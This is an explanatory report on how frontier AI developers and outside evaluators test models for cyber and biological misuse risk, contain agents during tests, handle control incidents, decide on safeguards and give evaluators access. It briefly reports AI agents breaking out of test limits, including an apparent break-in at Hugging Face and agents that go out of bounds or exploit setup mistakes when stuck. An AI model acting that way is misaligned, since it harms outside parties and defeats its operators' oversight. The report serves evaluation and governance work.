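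Cutting off the internet makes a test less realistic, but testers can partly make up for this by installing the tools the model is likely to need or allowing connections to a few approved addresses. The score may still understate the model's ability, but for most tests that is better than risking the model attacking a stranger's system. Testers should report the restriction next to the score so that readers can allow for it. Biology and chemistry question sets pose much less of a containment problem, because a model without tools can only write answers.

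Leaving the developer's cyber filters on would spoil a capability test, but testers can add a monitor that blocks only actions outside the test's scope. Anthropic now uses such a monitor in its own cyber tests, where it also ends the task and alerts a person. False alarms could distort the results of long tests. A monitor that wrongly flagged one action in a thousand would end about 63 percent of runs lasting a thousand actions, so testers need to report how many runs it stopped.

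Anthropic has asked outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow similar rules. Their tests should have no internet access by default, and they should check this before every evaluation. Each prompt should state what is out of bounds as an instruction, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as a claim about the environment, which may turn out to be false. Stating these limits makes it easier for the model to tell that it is being tested. This matters little when measuring what a model can do, but more when finding out how it would behave unprompted.

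Anthropic also asks testers to confirm that every challenge has a solution, since agents are more likely to go out of bounds when they are stuck. This is sensible for ordinary tasks but conflicts with the need for harder tests. UK AISI's Zero Energy range, for example, has no planted route, so its designers could not have confirmed beforehand that it could be solved. Tests without a confirmed solution therefore need the strictest containment.

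### What CAISSI asks of testers

In October 2026 CAISSI, the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) groups them into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. According to gHale's *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (2026), they are meant especially for unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards.

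The document defines a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant, uninstructed action that compromises the operator's limits, whether or not it affects an outsider. The limits can be implicit, so the British case qualifies even though UK AISI never told the agents to leave outsiders alone. What OpenAI's staff saw in late May, about six weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, would probably qualify too. A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one.

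Much of the preparation is ordinary security work. Testers should give an agent only the access it needs, send any network traffic through a monitored gateway, state the scope of the task clearly and be able to stop the agent quickly. They should also expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in the setup. The summer's tests did not assume this, and several depended on one setting being correct or on the model behaving well.

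NIST, NSA and CISA also want organisations to rehearse their response, give outsiders a way to report an incident, and check that the monitors work. After an incident, organisations should preserve the evidence and strengthen their containment before restarting. They should also coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

An outside auditor could check most of this, but nobody has to comply. Each organisation sets its own criteria for incident severity, and the document leaves further work on severity scores for later. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) says the agency also plans to update its general guidance on cybersecurity incidents.

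### The European inquiries

The European Commission may be able to impose penalties. On 14 October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. The Commission had sent both companies requests for information and wanted to know whether the breaches had affected any organisations in the EU. Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report from 4 December that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said it was still assessing the companies' replies.

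The AI Act allows fines of up to 3 percent of a company's yearly sales, but it exempts research. Constantin (2026) reported in October, in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, that lawyers dispute whether the Act covers incidents during testing. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

If the exemption covers these tests, the law will not apply at the stage when models have the fewest safeguards. But heavy fines could discourage companies from looking for incidents and disclosing them. Anthropic found its cases by searching its own records, and the victims it reached would not otherwise have known about them. The Commission could reduce that risk by setting smaller fines for companies that promptly search for incidents and disclose them.

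## From results to a decision

When testing ends, the developer has to decide whether the model has reached its threshold. If it hasn't, the developer can usually release it with ordinary protections, but a model that has reached the threshold needs stronger ones. Results that can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold are harder to act on, and both of the best-known decisions of 2025 were based on results of this kind.

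How much doubt a developer should tolerate depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose missing a danger would be 100 times as bad as adding unnecessary safeguards, and the safeguards would prevent the harm. The developer should then add them whenever the chance that the model has crossed the threshold is above 1 percent, even if it is 95 percent sure the model falls short. Nobody knows the real ratio, and few misuse tests can give 99 percent confidence. But a company that says it has ruled out a danger should at least state how sure it had to be before saying so.

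### The precautionary decisions of 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model it had released under its ASL-3 protections. The evidence in Anthropic's *System card* (2025) included trials of how much the model helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, experts' questioning of the model, long virology tasks and a test of whether it could design DNA that would get past suppliers' screening. In internal tests, Opus 4 was also more effective than earlier models at advising novices on how to make such weapons.

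None of this proved that the model had crossed the threshold. In TIME's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said the company did not claim to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Under Anthropic's policy at the time, that doubt was enough to require the stronger protections.

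Anthropic could act on that doubt quickly because it had prepared. According to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company began work on the protections when its best model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet need them. A company with no safeguards ready has to delay its product unless it finds the evidence reassuring, which gives it an incentive to judge the evidence too leniently.

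Kaplan did not rule out lowering the protections if further tests showed that the model didn't need them. That month, Anthropic loosened the standard's requirements on theft, arguing that theft adds little to the risk from amateurs. That is true of theft by amateurs themselves, but someone else may steal a valuable model for other reasons, and the copy could then spread. Anthropic still has the safeguards on use but no longer has the rule that required it to act when in doubt, so an equally inconclusive result would leave it more discretion today than in 2025.

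OpenAI followed two months later with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web, run code and work through a task by itself. Fortune (2025) reported that it was the first product OpenAI had classed as High for biological risk. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called the classification precautionary.

Part of the evidence came from specialists who worked through their own biological scenarios from start to finish, using a version of the model that refused nothing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that they scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and a novice. SecureBio ran external tests and attacked the safeguards, and OpenAI offered rewards to people who found weaknesses in its biological protections, according to AI Agent Index's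 *ChatGPT Agent*.

OpenAI placed the agent above its risk threshold, even though the agent performed much like o3 on the company's own dangerous-capability tests. OpenAI had left o3, an earlier model, below the threshold while calling its models "on the cusp". Transformer's *OpenAI hits the biorisk alarm with Agent* noted, however, that the agent appeared riskier than its predecessors on certain tests. Either decision was defensible on this evidence, but readers could not tell which result had put the agent above the threshold.

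*Risky Business*, from NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision to act without definitive proof as a model for other developers. OpenAI soon repeated that decision with the reasoning version of GPT-5, classing it as High in almost the same words. By August 2026 the company was applying similar reasoning to the next level up, Critical, when it could not rule out that Astra had reached that level for cyberattack.

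### Holding models back in 2026

The evidence was clearer for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, because it was the first model to finish UK AISI's simulated attack on a corporate network. Anthropic delayed the public release and let cyber defenders use a preview first.

No written threshold required this restriction. Anthropic had dropped cyber operations from its policy two months earlier, so it based one of the strictest release decisions any developer has taken on its own judgment of a harm the policy no longer listed. It is encouraging that Anthropic acted anyway, but outsiders had no published standard for predicting the decision or for telling when the restriction should end. The restriction did not last long as a general rule. The public already had access to Mythos and Fable models by June, when the government's export controls interrupted that access.

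Z.ai's decision on GLM-5.3 in August was smaller and harder to reverse. The company had trained the model specifically to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. Axios reported that it scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, which tests the ability to find known flaws, ahead of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Among the models Z.ai tested, only those two scored higher on ExploitBench. Z.ai said its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them of critical or high severity.

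Because of this, Z.ai held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's controls. Selected security partners had access in the meantime, and the company offered to scan the code of open-source projects for bugs. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model after release.

The controls were therefore less valuable than the delay itself, which mainly gave defenders a head start. Two weeks is short when many organisations take months to install a fix. Announcing the length in advance also tied the release to a date instead of a threshold, such as partners having fixed the worst flaws they found. Anthropic could extend its restrictions on Mythos if new evidence came in, whereas Z.ai could not add any after the two weeks ended.

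### How to read a system card

OpenAI's recent cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.2 Astra show what a careful reader can and can't learn from such a document.

The most useful part of a test report is a statement, written before the tests, of what result would have alarmed the company. The GPT-6.2 card includes new biology tests without published answers, and OpenAI calls two of them exploratory. That is an honest label for a new test, but it means a reader who sees a score of 60 percent cannot tell whether 80 percent would have changed anything.

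The tested version of GPT-6.2 compares well with its predecessors. SecureBio had a configuration without refusals, so its results measure the model's capabilities, whereas the GPT-5.5 results partly reflected that model's refusals.

In an August 2026 update to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI says it runs capability tests at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound of capabilities". This is good practice, but the result isn't an upper bound, because better tools, more attempts or further training could still raise the score.

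The same update says that OpenAI runs its safety tests, such as those for disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning settings in its products, because most people use the models that way. This makes sense for estimating what an ordinary user will see, but someone planning an attack would choose the setting that gives the most help, and a model may refuse more or less often when it reasons for longer. To judge the risk of misuse, readers need the refusal rate and the capability score at the same setting. A card that reports a high capability score at one setting and good behaviour at another has not shown that the model is both capable and well protected at any single setting.

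The human baseline has become less informative as models have improved. OpenAI's models were already outscoring SecureBio's virologists before GPT-6.2, so outscoring them again does little to show which side of a threshold the new model is on. This kind of baseline can support a High classification, but it can't help much with Critical, which depends on whether the model lets an expert do something new.

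Finally, the conclusion has to follow from the results. The August update finds that neither of the models it covers reaches High in AI self-improvement, and applies the safeguards OpenAI had already described for GPT-5.6. If a new model is about as capable as the last one, keeping the same safeguards is reasonable, provided they were adequate for the last one. If several cards in a row make this comparison, the reader has to go back to the first to find the original reasons for considering the safeguards adequate.

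### Strong scores and reassuring verdicts

The sharpest criticism of these documents is that companies publish impressive scores and then declare the model safe without explaining how the scores support that conclusion. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) reviews reports by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic from the first half of 2025 and finds this problem at all three companies.

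OpenAI reported four biology tests for o3. It described one as close to saturated, and o3 matched or beat human experts on the others. OpenAI still placed o3 below High and didn't explain why. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous abilities in this area, but it shared results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic put Opus 4 under ASL-3 and released Sonnet 4 without it. Anthropic said Sonnet 4 was below "the thresholds of concern", but mostly did not explain what its thresholds meant or which test results it had based the decision on.

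Cyber reports had the same gap. One OpenAI model solved 70 percent of the professional-level challenges, but OpenAI argued that its models could not succeed at them "sufficiently". Stein-Perlman accepted that Google DeepMind's cyber scores looked low enough to be reassuring, but the company hadn't said what would change its conclusion.

Stein-Perlman also thought the companies' tests failed to draw out their models' full abilities. On one set of AI research tasks, Anthropic reported a score of 0.21 for a version of Claude that had previously scored 0.51 in METR's tests. Google DeepMind raised a score from about 0.15 to about 0.72 by recalculating it to allow several attempts. Neither example concerns weapons, and Stein-Perlman chose them because they looked bad, so they don't show how large the error usually is, but a reader who isn't told the method can misjudge the score by a factor of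 two or more.

A reader of the post defended the high bar, arguing that current tests don't measure long-term memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on them and still be of limited use in practice. This position is reasonable, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues gives it some support. But the company itself should make the argument in the report, with evidence. The same reader couldn't see how the argument would justify treating Opus 4 as dangerous and Sonnet 4 as safe.

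OpenAI and Anthropic have since improved their practice by treating their leading models as if they could help novices with known biological weapons. Instead of explaining why an expert-level score is harmless, they now have to show that their safeguards work, which outsiders can test. OpenAI also states the reasoning effort used to get its scores.

The original complaint still applies to the higher thresholds, such as Anthropic's for new weapons, where the company doesn't specify in advance which tests will decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. Models keep getting closer to these thresholds, and it would be better to define clearly what counts as crossing one before a model does.

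Companies have a case for publishing less than critics want. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that some safety information would be useful to malicious actors, and that some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. This is a good reason to withhold test questions, particular routes to a weapon and the weak points of a filter, but a poor reason to withhold the score that would have counted as crossing a threshold. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that the cutoff was 70 percent, and a developer tempted to train its model to stay just below the cutoff already knows where it is.

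Stein-Perlman doubted that better reports would change much, because companies' results might not affect their safeguards. The decisions on Opus 4 and ChatGPT agent are evidence against the strongest form of that view. In both cases, inconclusive tests led the company to add protections that cost it money and annoyed some customers.

### What outside evaluators need

When a company can't publish its evidence, the alternative is to show it to someone independent. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, separate what such a person needs into access to the model, information about it, and time. They describe three levels:

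| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: ask questions and read the answers | Minimal | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box: also see some internals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Substantial | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: see everything inside the model and train it further | Comprehensive | A step change, or a release that depends on the result |

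The levels are an attempt to define "appropriate" access, which the EU Code of Practice calls for but doesn't define. Testers who can only query a model have black-box access, even if they are given a version that doesn't refuse requests. That isn't enough to find the worst case for an open-weight model, because attackers will be able to train the model further, which these testers can't do.

Time is often the tightest limit. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, UK AISI and Apollo Research, a company that tests for deceptive behaviour in models, each had less than a week with it. SecureBio had four days with GPT-6.2 before delivering its preliminary findings. A week is long enough to run existing question sets, but it leaves little time to design a new test or to find out whether a surprisingly low score came from the model or from a mistake in the setup. Charnock and colleagues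 put the long end of the range of access times at more than 20 working days.

Deeper access carries risks. An evaluator given a model version that refuses nothing could misuse it or let it leak, and one who works for several companies may carry know-how between them. Temporary accounts, activity logs and secure rooms reduce these risks in other industries, and Charnock and colleagues think they would do so here. They also suggest that the benefits may outweigh the drawbacks, since companies already invite evaluators voluntarily. That inference is weak, because companies may benefit from the access they have chosen to give without benefiting from the access evaluators would need.

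Control over publication matters as much as access. The contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 required evaluators to get written approval before publishing their work, and treated the outputs of any unreleased model as confidential. OpenAI says that it reviews the work for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. It offers to pay all its outside assessors, though some decline. Even so, evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism.

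In September 2026 OpenAI published principles for outside assessors that include time for the company to fix problems before they become public (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). A delay is plainly right when assessors find a working attack on a filter, but if they find that a model is more capable than the company said, a delay could mean that the public learns this only after the release.

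### Evaluators inside the companies

The incidents of summer 2026 led to another objection to the usual arrangement. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody testing a finished model could have caught the Hugging Face break-in, because it arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research wants evaluators to work inside the developer with the same access as employees. It has an interest in the idea because it hoped to do this work itself, but the argument is sound and also applies to theft and misuse by insiders.

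Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed such evaluators in September 2026, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access". Anthropic acted first. In October it gave six METR staff laptops, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk-assessment team, and encouraged employees to share information with them. IT之家's *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not pay METR, which takes no donations from AI companies or their staff and relies on individuals, charities and government bodies such as UK AISI. Critics quoted in the article still see a possible conflict of interest, point to failures in financial auditing and want stronger government regulation.

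Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require redactions in categories set beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*).

An early test of redaction in practice came on 5 November with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). For this assessment, Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, which covers much more than the categories it had announced. It removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and list the kinds of evidence removed. Readers have to trust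 METR's reading of the redacted evidence, though METR thought much of it had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research and METR, along with Transluce and Goodfire, which study models' behaviour and inner workings. The programme's terms are narrower than Anthropic's.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Limits on publication |
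|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Six people, with about the access of Anthropic's risk team | No veto; redactions in set categories |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert controls | Six people for four months, within an agreed scope | Redactions of confidential information; OpenAI must confirm what employees say, unless Apollo can establish it independently |
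| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with a handful of models | Redactions of non-public information; nothing on models used only inside OpenAI |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce takes no payment, will publish which requests OpenAI refused, and will send an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will see results on internal models that the public won't, but this is useful only if the committee is willing to act on them.

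Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the evaluator's right to explain the limits of its assessment as essential. If OpenAI declines to confirm something an employee said, Apollo can report the refusal and how it affected the conclusions. This keeps readers from mistaking a restricted assessment for a complete one, though it can't replace the missing evidence.

Safety researchers were disappointed. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Von Arx said colleagues are the people who "tell you what you're missing". OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to people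 who aren't on the approved list, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors over time.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of partners and the fact that OpenAI had admitted them voluntarily, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's part looked like contract work, since its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. METR has more freedom to set its own priorities in its first assignment, a search for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date.

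For misuse, what an outside assessment covers matters more than its terms. OpenAI's first assessments examine whether a model might act against its developer during training or internal use. None tests whether a model could help someone make a weapon or attack a network. Anthropic lists SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture among its evaluators, but METR's November assessment was about how much AI speeds up research. The closest outside scrutiny in the industry is therefore of risks other than misuse, while outside tests for biological misuse still depend mostly on a few weeks' access to a model shortly before release.

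### Questions to ask of a published evaluation

1. Who is supposed to cause which harm, and does the test measure a step where that person would get stuck?
2. Did the developer write down beforehand what result would count as crossing the threshold, and how sure it needed to be?
3. Which version did the testers have, and were its refusals and filters on or off?
4. How many attempts, what tools and how large a computing budget did the model get, and was the score still rising at the end?
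5. Who were the people in the human baseline, and did they have a fair chance to do well?
6. If the conclusion relies on safeguards, did anyone attack them at the settings where the model is most capable?
7. If the conclusion is that the model is no worse than an earlier one, what was the evidence for the earlier one?
8. Who outside the company checked the work, how long did they have, who paid them, and what could the company remove from their report?
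9. What new result would make the company change its decision, and could it still do so after release?
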